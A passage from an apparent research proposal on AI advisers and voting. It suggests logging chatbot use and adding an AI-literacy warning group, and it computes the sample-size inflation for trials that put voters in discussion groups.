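The researchers should also log whether participants use a chatbot during the thirty days. A group that receives a short warning before talking to the AI would also be useful, because *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested such a warning, and the warning takes no time away from the decision.

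### From individuals to groups

Participants who vote alone can't persuade each other, as assembly members do. A second trial could put people in groups of five who discuss the proposal before voting. Their answers would then resemble each other, so each extra person in a group adds less information. For groups of m people whose answers correlate at r, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

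If r is 0.05, a trial with groups of five needs 1.2 times as many people, or about 2,620 per condition. A trial with full assemblies of 51 would need 3.5 times as many, or about 150 assemblies per condition, which is hardly practical.

The researchers could give all five members of some small groups the same adviser, and give each member of the other groups a different one. If shared errors matter as much as the Condorcet calculation suggests, groups with different advisers should reach the right majority decision more often, even if their individual members are no better informed.
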